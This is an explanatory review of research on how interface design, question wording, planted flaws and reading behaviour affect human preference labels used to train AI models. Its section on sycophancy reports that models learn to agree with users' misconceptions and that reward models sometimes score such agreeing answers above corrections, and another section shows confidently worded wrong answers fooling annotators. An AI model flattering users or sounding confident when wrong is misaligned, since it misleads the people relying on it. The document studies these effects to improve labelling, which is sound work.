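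The regret formula above assumes that a given move always has the same result. When results depend on chance, regret is based on the expected result of each decision. Buying a lottery ticket that wins therefore still counts as a mistake under regret, but as a good decision under partial return.

In a similar game, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. They also suspected that training or a different interface could lead people to base their choices on either one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested this idea.

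### Three ways to steer annotators

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first taught all participants how the game awarded points and let them practise. The researchers could therefore calculate which clip each rule favoured and check how well the rule predicted people's choices. In each experiment, they compared a control group with participants they had steered towards a rule.

The first method was to show the quantity on screen. One group saw the partial return of each clip, another saw its regret under the name "opportunity cost", and the control group saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but their choices shifted towards the rule that matched the numbers they saw. Developers could not use this method in practice because they would already need to know the reward, which they collect the labels to infer.

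The second method was training. Participants learned to calculate one of the quantities, practised on example pairs with feedback and learned which cues to ignore. The researchers also changed the question for these groups, for example to "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the question.

Finally, the researchers changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

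The table shows whether each method moved choices towards the intended rule, compared with the control group.

| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then labelling in the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then labelling in a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
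| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |
| Rewording the question in a game with chance | 10 | Not tested | Not significantly |

The new game in the third row had a spaceship instead of a van, and different point values. Participants who had learned to use partial return kept using it in the new game, but those who had learned regret made choices that fitted regret no better than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and participants also had to learn a new game. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial return group 1.2. The regret group also rated itself worse at calculating regret than the partial return group rated itself at calculating partial return.

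There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already followed regret more closely than the trained group followed partial return. If people judge decisions naturally, making them do the arithmetic may add effort without changing their answers. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret intuitively instead, but they have not tested this.

In the game with chance, the van could enter a tunnel and come out of another at random. One question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people weigh the points earned and where the van ended up, including the effects of luck. It did not move their preferences significantly towards that rule, but did move them significantly towards regret. The authors had chosen the wordings by voting among themselves, and this result suggests that such a vote is a poor guide to how annotators will read a question.

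Several features of the design weaken these results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded and replaced 19 of 49 participants in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment because they misunderstood the game or seemed inattentive. The researchers tested comprehension after the labelling, so the training could affect who passed. They removed 1 of 11 people trained in regret, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups. They argue from their full results that the training did more than teach people the points. The significance tests treat each label as separate evidence, although about 500 labels came from ten people.

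Training people to follow the assumed rule did not always improve the driving program trained on their labels. Labels from people trained in regret led to near-perfect driving more often than the control group's labels, but labels from people trained in partial return did worse than the control group's in the original game. The researchers attribute the worse result to a weakness of partial return, which can leave several different rewards consistent with the same labels. They conclude that all the training improved the learned reward, but their results table contradicts this.

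### Measuring preferences or shaping them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed only how participants turned their values into choices, not the values themselves. This is plausible in their game, where the points define success. But when trained participants rated how often they agreed with their rule, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), the average was 6.3 for regret and only 4.2 for partial return. People in the partial-return group were following a rule they did not fully accept.

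Their labels can still be useful if the developer remembers which question they were asked. Someone can honestly say that clip A earned more points and that clip B showed better driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of label. In the lottery example, one kind would show that winning is better than losing, and the other that buying a ticket is a mistake.

Chatbot answers have no list of points that would show whether an instruction clarifies people's preferences or replaces them. If a developer trains annotators to choose the shorter of two correct answers, agreement among them will rise even if most users like longer answers. The developer could test the rule by training one model on labels from instructed annotators and another on labels from uninstructed annotators, then asking ordinary users which model they prefer.

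Annotators may also change their answers because of what they think the labels are for. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals.

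These participants changed their decisions to teach the AI to make fair offers, even when they could not benefit from its training. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, the researchers' faculty at Washington University in St. Louis, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6 and sometimes gave up money for fairness. Participants who had trained an AI kept up the changed behaviour when they later played again, even after learning that their choices would no longer train one.

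Annotators might also change their preference labels if they know the labels will train a model. For example, an annotator might enjoy a sarcastic answer but reject it because they think an AI should not be sarcastic with everyone. That label would mislead a developer who wants to know what people enjoy, but it might be more useful to one who wants to know how people think an AI should behave. Treiman and colleagues studied people accepting or rejecting offers of money, not choosing between two answers, so the size of any such effect on preference labels is unknown. Researchers could measure it by giving two groups the same pairs and telling only one group that the labels will train a model.

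### Splitting long answers into claims

To compare two long answers, an annotator has to remember the first while reading the second. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a display designed to make this easier. GPT-4 splits each sentence into short claims that each contain one piece of information. A second model estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the display shows less relevant claims in paler grey.

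The two lists of claims appear side by side, and lines, each labelled with a keyword, join similar claims. For example, if both answers recommend visiting in spring, a line labelled "Spring" might join the two recommendations. Hovering over a keyword highlights the joined claims and the matching passages in the original answers, which stay on the screen. Annotators can also hide the lists and read only the full text.

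Shi and colleagues tested the display with 160 people, who each judged five pairs of answers with it and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Half the participants used the ordinary display first. The pairs came from the same Anthropic dataset that Dsouza and Kovatchev used. The researchers kept only pairs whose answers were similar in length and at least five sentences long, and left out topics that required specialist knowledge.

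With the ordinary display, participants chose the answer that the dataset marks as more helpful 61.6% of the time. With the new display, this rose to 66.3%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (p = 0.03). Among the 138 participants who had not reported complete certainty, the gain was 6.4 points (p = 0.006). However, participants reported their certainty after seeing the answers, so the display may have affected who was in this smaller group.

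The new display added an average of 18 seconds per comparison. Some participants said it helped with complex questions, while others found it distracting and preferred the ordinary display for simple ones. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the extra time. Researchers could test this by making users of the ordinary display wait 18 seconds longer before answering.

The study also used only ten pairs. The 160 participants made a total of 800 judgements with each display, and the gain amounts to about 38 additional matches with the dataset. This suggests that the display helped with these ten pairs, but a few unusually suitable pairs could account for most of the improvement. A second experiment with many more pairs and fewer judgements of each would better test whether the display helps with other answers.

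"Accuracy" here means agreement with the dataset's labels, which are earlier annotators' choices and also contain mistakes. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong at random. Over many pairs, even a perfect annotator would match only 80% of them, and a measured gain of 4.7 points would correspond to a true gain of 7.8. With only ten pairs, such errors do not average out. If two of the ten labels are wrong and the display helps people judge those pairs correctly, the improvement lowers their measured accuracy. If the earlier annotators shared a bias, people might also match their labels more often by sharing it.

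In a smaller experiment with 36 people, Shi and colleagues removed either the lines between claims or the grey shading. Participants rated the full display most useful, at 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.94 without the lines and 3.81 without the shading. Their choices matched the dataset 66.7% of the time with the full display, 65.7% without the lines and 63.0% without the shading. With only 108 judgements per version, these differences amount to one and four judgements, so the experiment does not show which feature improved accuracy.

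The shading also gives an AI model some influence over the labels. If the model classifies an important warning as irrelevant, many annotators may overlook it, and they may even agree with each other more often. Shi and colleagues kept the original text available because of this risk. They also say the display is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without reading the whole answer.

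### A highlighting tool that annotators rarely used

*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) describes an interface that let annotators choose which words to highlight. The six annotators had worked for Google judging summaries for at least six months. In interviews, they told the researchers that they wanted more readable text and a quicker way to see where a summary overlapped with the original article. When they selected a word, the new interface showed them every other place it appeared in the article and the summaries.

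Agreement fell from an average kappa of 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one. However, the task also changed, from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many of the best summaries as annotators liked. Annotators also had months of practice with the old interface and none with the new one. Over the last 100 annotations with the new interface, kappa was 0.52, which suggests that some of the drop came from unfamiliarity.

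All six annotators said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it, while another selected 509 words. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may feel pressure to praise a new tool. Researchers who want to know whether a feature helps should therefore record how much annotators use it as well as ask for their opinions.

The new interface also recorded when annotators switched their top choice. The number of switches was related to how much annotators agreed with each other, so it may help to identify difficult comparisons. Collecting this information requires no extra effort from annotators, but researchers cannot tell from it why annotators hesitated.

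### Lessons from survey research

Survey researchers have studied for decades how small changes to a form affect people's answers. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) attribute many of these effects to the effort of answering. People have to understand the question, recall what is relevant, reach a judgement and fit it to the available options, and many take shortcuts, such as choosing the first acceptable option. They also tend not to read instructions or click on links to definitions, which may be why one of Gooding's annotators ignored the highlighting tool.

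Some experiments have tested these ideas on data labelling, though with single items instead of pairs. In one that Eckman and colleagues describe, annotators labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Some answered both questions on one screen and others on separate screens. Those with separate screens reported more of both, and models trained on their labels performed better on several measures. Separate questions may have made people consider each one properly. But survey respondents also tend to say "yes" to yes/no questions whatever the content, so a higher count alone does not show that the labels are more accurate.

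This could matter for preference labels, because many projects ask about several qualities and an overall preference on one page. If an annotator decides early that answer A is better, they may give it the higher mark for accuracy without checking. Separate screens might prevent this, but they would also make people reread long answers, and the tweet experiment cannot show whether the benefit would outweigh the extra reading.

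The order of items can matter too. In another experiment on hate speech, annotators were less likely to flag tweets that appeared later. They may have become tired or bored, or very hateful tweets may have made later ones seem mild, but the experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations. With pairs, a very bad answer early in a session might make later ones look good. Both answers in a later pair would benefit, so the effect on the choice could be small, but ratings on a strength scale might still shift. Shuffling the order for each annotator doesn't remove such effects, but it stops them from affecting the same items every time.

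Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Some think it encourages people to avoid effort, while others think that forcing an answer creates false opinions. In one labelling experiment, half the annotators had this option, and fewer than 3% of them chose it. The overall mix of labels stayed the same. Annotators may need the option less when they know exactly what to judge. In the training experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the control group answered "can't tell" for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 3 for the group trained in partial return and 9 for the group trained in regret.

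Answers suggested by a computer can save time, but they may also lead annotators to accept the computer's mistakes. Examples in the instructions carry a similar risk, because people rely on them too heavily and overlook cases that look different.

Eckman and colleagues recommend short, unambiguous questions that a 13- or 14-year-old could read, with any definitions in the question itself. They knew of no research on whether this improves labels. Survey organisations often spend weeks or months interviewing people about how they understand a draft question before using it. Developers could test a word like "helpful" in the same way.

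### Which design choices have evidence behind them

In the table, a choice counts as tested only if an experiment compared it with an alternative. Mixed results include effects that appeared in some conditions but not in others.

| Design choice | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two candidates instead of rating each one | Mixed results | More agreement among painting experts, but little difference among students judging chatbot replies |
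| Removing the tie option | Untested | Painting experts who declared more ties agreed less, but nobody assigned them a format at random |
| Training annotators to apply an explicit rule | Mixed results | Worked in one game, but only one of two rules carried over to another |
| Rewording the question | Mixed results | Small effects on paths in a game, one of them unintended |
| Telling annotators that their labels will train an AI | Untested for preference labels | Changed people's decisions in a bargaining game |
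| Splitting answers into linked claims | Tested | A gain of 4.7 points on ten pairs, with earlier human labels as the standard |
| Letting annotators highlight words | Untested by itself | Agreement fell in a pilot that also changed the task |
| Asking about each quality on a separate screen | Tested only on single items | More tweets marked as hateful or offensive, and better models |
| Offering "don't know" | Tested only on single items | Few people used it, and the mix of labels did not change |
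| Simplifying the instructions | Untested | Recommended on the basis of survey research |

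## Experiments that plant a flaw or an irrelevant cue in the candidates

Researchers can also test annotators by altering the candidates. They might give one of two equally good answers an irrelevant advantage, such as a better position on the screen, or plant a mistake in one answer and count how often annotators prefer it anyway. They make these changes before anyone judges the answers, whereas some other experiments swap the answer an annotator has just chosen, to test memory. Because the researchers know in advance which choices would reveal a bias, they can separate systematic bias from random error, which agreement figures cannot do.

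Suppose 500 annotators each compare two copies of the same answer, one plain and one with bold headings. If they choose at random, the copy with headings will usually win between 46% and 54% of the time. If it wins 60% of the time, the headings almost certainly influenced them. Two annotators would agree only about 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the agreement rate would not reveal this influence.

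Several of the main experiments date from 2023 and used answers from models of that time. They show which cues can mislead people, but the size of each effect may differ with current models.

### Position, popularity and distraction

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested how three irrelevant cues affect crowd workers. For each cue, 75 workers compared AI answers to questions such as whether Queen Elizabeth I read Jean-Paul Sartre, with a reference answer on the screen. Each worker judged 15 pairs twice, making 30 judgements in total. Three workers judged each of the 750 screens per cue.

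The researchers showed each pair of answers twice and moved the cue to the other answer the second time. To test position, they swapped the order of the answers. To test popularity, they added a note that 85% of people believed one system was better, then said the same of the other system. To test distraction, they added an irrelevant sentence about one system, such as "System B likes to eat apples and oranges", then moved it to the other.

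A pair counted as biased if the worker followed the cue both times. A worker with a firm preference would never do this, because they would choose the same answer twice. Guessing would produce it in 25% of pairs. The observed rates were 20% for position, 35% for distraction and 47% for popularity.

The 20% for position leaves open whether position had an effect. Workers could choose the first answer both times or the second answer both times, and Koo and colleagues report only the larger of these two rates. If both rates were about 20%, workers were inconsistent but favoured neither position overall. If the smaller rate was close to zero, the favoured position won about 60% of all choices. Workers also saw both versions of a pair in one sitting, so some may have recognised the pair and repeated their earlier choice, which would hide an effect of position.

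Random order is the usual remedy. Showing every pair both ways also measures the bias, but doubles the number of labels.

Popularity had the clearest effect, since guessing cannot explain a rate of 47%. Following a majority is sometimes reasonable. In the example about Elizabeth I, both answers amounted to "no", so a worker had little else to go on. But someone who copies a majority adds no new information, and if the majority is made up, as it was here, the label is worthless. Hiding other people's votes until the annotator has chosen would remove this influence, so the remedy hardly needs testing.

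The distraction result is harder to explain. The sentence about a fondness for apples is irrelevant to the quality of a system's answer, but some workers may have taken it as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted. Removing everything annotators do not need from the screen would prevent this.

### Short and correct, or long and wrong?

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted flaws in answers to 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote a correct answer of about 100 words to each question. It also wrote versions with factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar, and a version of each about half as long. The researchers checked all the answers by hand and edited them where necessary.

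The major factual errors were blatant. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", supposedly a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Crowd workers judged every pair of versions in both orders, 5,280 comparisons in all. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of these comparisons. Both groups could declare a tie. The table shows how often the full-length correct answer should beat each of the other versions, based on the resulting Elo ratings and counting a tie as half a win.

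| Competing version | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, half the length | 67% | 68% |
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| About three minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| About three major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |

Crowd workers penalised a correct answer for being short more than they penalised a long answer for having major errors. Based on their ratings, the long answer with major errors would be expected to beat the short correct one 58% of the time, compared with only 31% based on the experts' ratings. The experts' figures are rough because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. The experts were well-educated readers, not specialists in stress or any other topic.

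GPT-4 wrote each version from scratch, so the versions differ in more than the planted flaw. For the question about stress, the correct answer recommends regular exercise, while the one with minor errors suggests tennis, yoga or a marathon. Such differences partly average out over 40 questions. Editing only the relevant facts in one correct answer, for example by changing "eight hours of sleep" to "four hours of sleep", would isolate the flaw better.

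Wu and Aji then asked annotators to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, but this did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgements. Even when asked only about accuracy, the crowd workers rated short answers with major errors (955) nearly the same as short answers with no errors (963).

Asking about accuracy separately did not remove the effect of length either. Crowd workers rated the long correct answer 93 points higher for accuracy than the short correct one, and experts rated it 140 points higher, although neither contained an error. Annotators may have treated completeness as part of accuracy, or their overall impression of an answer may have influenced their accuracy rating.

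Crowd workers also had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a judgement. All of them had this delay, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped, but many still failed to penalise obvious errors. Twenty seconds is about enough time to read only one of the longer answers at a normal pace.

The paper is inconsistent about position bias. Its introduction describes the crowd workers as almost unbiased, but its analysis reports that they clearly preferred the first answer. The experts leaned towards the second. These preferences should have had little effect on the ratings, since every annotator's comparisons covered both orders.

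### Errors in a confident voice

Annotators may also fail to notice that an answer is wrong because it sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several language models hidden instructions to answer in an authoritative or cautious tone. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers marked each answer for errors, and another scored its overall quality.

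Changing a model's tone can affect how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group reported a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more errors in the more assertive answers, while the crowd workers found fewer. Instructing the workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google did not prevent this. The researchers also tested complicated language, which had no significant effect on how many factual errors the workers reported.

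The researchers checked a small sample of 300 answers for each type of error, or about 60 per style, so the percentages in the last column may rest on only 6 to 14 wrong answers each. They also knew what they were testing, which could have influenced their checks. Still, the gap between the two groups for assertive answers is 22 percentage points, far too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

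These workers saw two answers on each screen but looked for errors in each one separately. If people fail to notice that a confident answer is wrong, its tone can also affect their preference labels. The overall scores suggest such an effect, since they had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. That correlation may instead arise because good answers seem more assertive, but the cautious instructions also led to the lowest scores, which is some evidence that tone affects the score.

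In another test, Hosking and colleagues paired an answer with one that the same model had written to a completely different request. Workers correctly scored the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time. But they also marked it as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although being off topic doesn't make an answer false or inconsistent. A bad overall impression had affected their judgements on narrower questions.

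Asking about errors before asking for an overall score seems to change what people reward. Some workers gave an overall score after going through a list of errors, while others gave one without seeing the list. Nearly every kind of error was more strongly linked to the score for workers who had seen it. Developers could use this to make accuracy count for more, but a checklist cannot help with errors that annotators fail to find.

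Showing annotators the relevant source passage beside each answer might help more, because they would not have to search for it. Researchers could test this by showing the passages to half the annotators and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. None of the 2023 experiments made this comparison. Koo and colleagues gave every worker a reference answer, while Hosking and colleagues left everyone to search for themselves.

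### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 266 misconceptions to test whether people would choose a sycophantic answer over a correct one. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer agreed with the user, and the other explained why the user was wrong. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access.

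The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that were harder to recognise. The researchers ranked the misconceptions by difficulty by asking the model Claude 2 how likely each claim was to be true. For the hardest claims, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the answer that agreed with the claim higher than the correction 45% of the time.

To make the false answers convincing, Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 answers that agreed with each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Training on human approval can also make wrong answers more convincing.

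The workers did not necessarily hold the mistaken belief themselves, so the experiment measured whether a persuasive falsehood can fool a third party, not whether people like to hear that they are right. To test that preference, researchers would first have to find annotators who believe the claim, and could then compare their choices with those of people who have no opinion.

The researchers also looked for signs of the same preference in 15,000 existing labels from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

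Agreeing with users is often appropriate, since many of them are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore judged the user's claim separately from the answer. An AI grader assigned each claim to a category, such as valid, invalid or contested, and scored how much each answer supported it. In tests, the grader matched human judges about 92% of the time on whether an answer agreed inappropriately.

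Across three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable answer modestly more often than the less agreeable one. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9% and equally agreeable in the rest, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Arena, a public voting site, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

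How much annotators favoured the more agreeable answer varied between valid and invalid claims, which suggests that they did not simply like agreement. In the Anthropic data, they favoured it by 14.5 points for valid factual claims but by only 3.4 for invalid moral claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. On Arena, the margin was larger for invalid moral claims (23.4 points) than for valid factual ones (14.2). In Community Alignment, annotators favoured the less agreeable answer to invalid moral claims by 2.3 points.

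The difference between the datasets might come from the annotators' role. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so they may dislike being corrected. Anthropic's workers chose as if they had written the requests, while Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison cannot show whether the role matters. Researchers could test this by showing the same pairs to two groups and asking one to choose as the user and the other as the user's adviser.

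### When length is a good reason

A longer answer can be better because it includes more of what the reader needs. Wu and Aji's short answers had room for less advice, so the annotators who rated them lower were not necessarily biased. Researchers can call a preference for length a bias only if they show that it persists when the extra words are of no use.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came close to such a test with experienced lawyers and a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote drafts for 30 legal tasks, with instructions to make their depth, precision and reasoning excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers chose the draft from the higher level 66.9% of the time. However, the higher-level draft was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers might just have been favouring length.

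The researchers then reversed the difference in length. For example, if an excellent draft had 1,000 words and a weaker one had 700, the model wrote a new weaker draft of about 1,300 words. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs after judging the originals. They preferred the excellent draft 70.3% of the time in the original pairs and 43.7% of the time in the altered pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 11 to 41 percentage points.

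Yang and colleagues use these two figures to estimate how much of the original preference came from length. Let Q be the advantage from everything except length and L the advantage from being longer, both in percentage points. If reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. At equal length, the excellent draft should therefore win about 57% of the time, and about two thirds of its original advantage is linked to length. The share of that advantage not linked to length is uncertain and could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

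The calculation also assumes that the new weaker drafts differed from the old ones only in length. A model that has to write 600 more words may well add useful analysis, and the lawyers may have been right to value it. The median comparison in the original study took just under two minutes, which suggests that many lawyers skimmed. However, each draft appeared in two comparisons, and the lawyers had to read it only once.

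The direction of the difference seemed to matter more than its size. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the better draft 64% of the time when the gap was smallest and 66% when it was largest. If they had been rewarding each extra useful point, a larger gap should have raised that share more. But the extra words in very long drafts may have been less useful, so this is only weak evidence that the lawyers were using a rule of thumb.

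Researchers could separate the effects of length and content by adding two kinds of text to the same answer. For example, the original answer could be a short explanation of how to descale a kettle with vinegar. One version adds a sentence that repeats the instructions in other words, and another adds a sentence of the same length that tells the reader to rinse the kettle before making tea. If annotators prefer both versions to the original equally often, they are rewarding length. If they prefer only the version with the rinsing advice, they are rewarding content.

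A simpler remedy is to match the lengths of the two candidates, as Shi and colleagues did when they tested their display of linked claims. This removes length as a cue, but it can also hide a real difference, because one model may need 200 words to say what another says in 100. Public leaderboards often let the lengths vary and adjust the scores statistically.

Rewriting can also change an answer's style while keeping its facts. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had AI models rewrite the over-explained passages in their own answers without changing the position taken or the facts. People preferred the rewritten answers to real posts from question-and-answer sites 67.4% of the time. The real posts also differed in content, so testing the effect of style would require comparing the rewritten answers with the models' original drafts.

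Specialist knowledge does not remove the problem. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness together explained the clinicians' choices slightly better than the accuracy and harmlessness scores did. The researchers call the first three surface features, but a doctor has good reason to want a clear and complete answer. The answers had no planted flaws, so the study cannot show how often clinicians preferred a polished answer that contained a dangerous mistake.

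Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a preference label when the clinician scored the rejected answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness. This makes the ranking reflect safety more closely, but the proposal assumes that even a tiny difference in safety outweighs everything else. For example, it would reverse the choice of a clinician who preferred a much clearer answer with a trivial inaccuracy.

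Confidence can also be a good reason to prefer a response if the annotator can't check the facts and the model sounds confident mainly when it is right. Hosking and colleagues broke this link with hidden instructions that made models sound confident whether or not their answers were right. Their results show that a confident tone can mislead people, but not how often it does so when models aren't told what tone to use.

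Researchers can separate the effect of tone from that of correctness by writing four versions of each answer, right or wrong and confident or cautious, with the same claims in both tones. Suppose annotators choose the right answer over the wrong one 80% of the time when both are cautious, but only 60% of the time when the wrong one is made confident. The confident tone has then lowered accuracy by 20 points. Researchers could repeat the test with a source beside each answer. If the drop shrinks to 5 points, annotators had mostly used tone as a substitute for checking. If it stays at 20, they either like a confident tone for its own sake or are not reading the sources.

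## Recordings of what annotators read and tests of what they remember choosing

Ziegler and colleagues could only guess how their annotators had read the summaries. Researchers have since recorded mouse and eye movements during preference tasks. Others have tested whether annotators recognise the answer they chose a moment earlier.

### Revealing text with the mouse

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred all the text on the screen. Annotators had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them, so the path of the mouse showed roughly what they read and for how long. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. Each of 300 crowd workers judged ten pairs, so three people judged each pair. A request and its two answers together averaged 356 words.

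The researchers counted re-reading when an annotator left the request or an answer and later returned to it for at least a second. Annotators re-read something in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they ended up choosing in 38.4% of trials, to the rejected answer in 25.4% and to the request in 26.1%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% finished on their chosen answer. Annotators may therefore check that their choice is good more often than they check that the other answer is bad.

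Annotators rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer, but they skipped more as it went on. On average, they skipped about 22 words of a rejected answer and 16 of a chosen one. Stopping halfway is reasonable if an answer is already clearly worse, but an annotator who does this will miss any useful warning or serious mistake in the last paragraph.

### Why re-reading and agreement may go together

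Agreement in this dataset was low. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which means two annotators chose the same answer a little over 62% of the time. Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, and those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often, but both links were weak. The published test results suggest that the rate of re-reading differed by only about six percentage points. Annotators who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, or about six seconds more for two answers of average length.

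These are correlations, so they do not show that re-reading improves labels. Careful annotators may re-read more and also judge better for other reasons, such as having understood the instructions. Annotators may read slowly because the two answers are close in quality, and people would disagree on such pairs however they read. Researchers could test whether re-reading helps by asking a random half of the annotators to look at both answers again before choosing.

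De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging annotators who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure. This fits their result for people who went back and forth between the answers, but not their result for re-reading in general. Treating all re-reading as a sign of doubt would flag some of the more dependable labels.

The blur may also change how people read. They cannot glance ahead or scan for a keyword, and they must uncover a passage again to reread it, so they may reread less and stop early. The mouse can rest on a word while the annotator thinks about something else. In earlier psychology experiments, the method gave results similar to eye tracking, but participants read only a sentence or two. Of the 20 participants who commented on the mouse tracking in a pilot study, seven complained that it slowed them down. Researchers could measure these effects by giving half the annotators ordinary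 text and comparing the two groups' choices.

### Do people read preferred answers differently?

Eye trackers let people read ordinary text. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people with at least a master's degree. Participants read two chatbot answers to each question, one after the other, then chose between them. They spent slightly more time per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

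However, "preferred" here refers to the rankings of the volunteers who built the original dataset, and the readers' own choices matched those rankings in only 58% of trials. If people do read more slowly when they like an answer less, the comparison would be reversed in the other 42% of trials, and the measured difference would be only 16% of the true one (58% minus 42%).

The wording of the answers may explain part of the result. When the researchers repeated the comparison using reading times that a model predicted from each answer's text alone, the times were still longer for rejected answers, but the difference was smaller. Preferred answers were also longer on average, and skipping the ends of long answers, as people did in PreferRead, lowers the average reading time per word.

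People's eye movements reveal more about their choice when they can see both candidates at once. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each made 60 choices between two AI-generated images. They looked at the chosen image slightly longer than the other (2.30 seconds compared with 2.13) and returned to it more often. A statistical model using measures like these predicted the choice correctly 68% of the time.

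The image people looked at last was a better predictor, at 76%. But their gaze shifted towards the chosen image only about a second before they pressed the key, so they may have been looking at the image they had already picked. Earlier experiments also suggest that looking at something can make people like it more, so it is hard to tell whether the looking or the preference came first.

Participants also switched their gaze between the images more often when they reported low confidence (0.38 times a second) than when they reported high confidence (0.31). Predictions of whether someone would report high confidence were correct 66% of the time when based on the number of switches, compared with 58% when based on response time and 55% when always guessing the more common answer. This fits the finding that annotators who went back and forth between answers disagreed more. It also suggests that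 switching may be a better sign of doubt than the response times used in Echenique and colleagues' model.

### Predicting labels from mouse movements

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tried to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Crowd workers picked a topic, asked questions about it and compared two chatbots' answers side by side. A website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where each worker was looking.

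Across 695 comparisons, models that used only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time. A model that also used mouse and gaze signals reached 64%, but this figure is probably too high because the researchers had picked the 50 most useful signals using all the labels, including those they later tested the model on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%.

Workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. This is compatible with the eye-tracking result for rejected answers, which concerned time per word. Someone who gives up on a confusing answer after two lines may read those lines slowly and still spend little time on the answer overall.

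Mouse data were more useful than webcam data, mainly because people had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll through a long answer, though with short answers they could leave it anywhere. People concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer but slightly further down in the left-hand one, so a model trained on one layout may work less well on another. Some signals were also recorded while workers were entering their preference, so part of the model's success may come from people looking back at an answer they had already picked.

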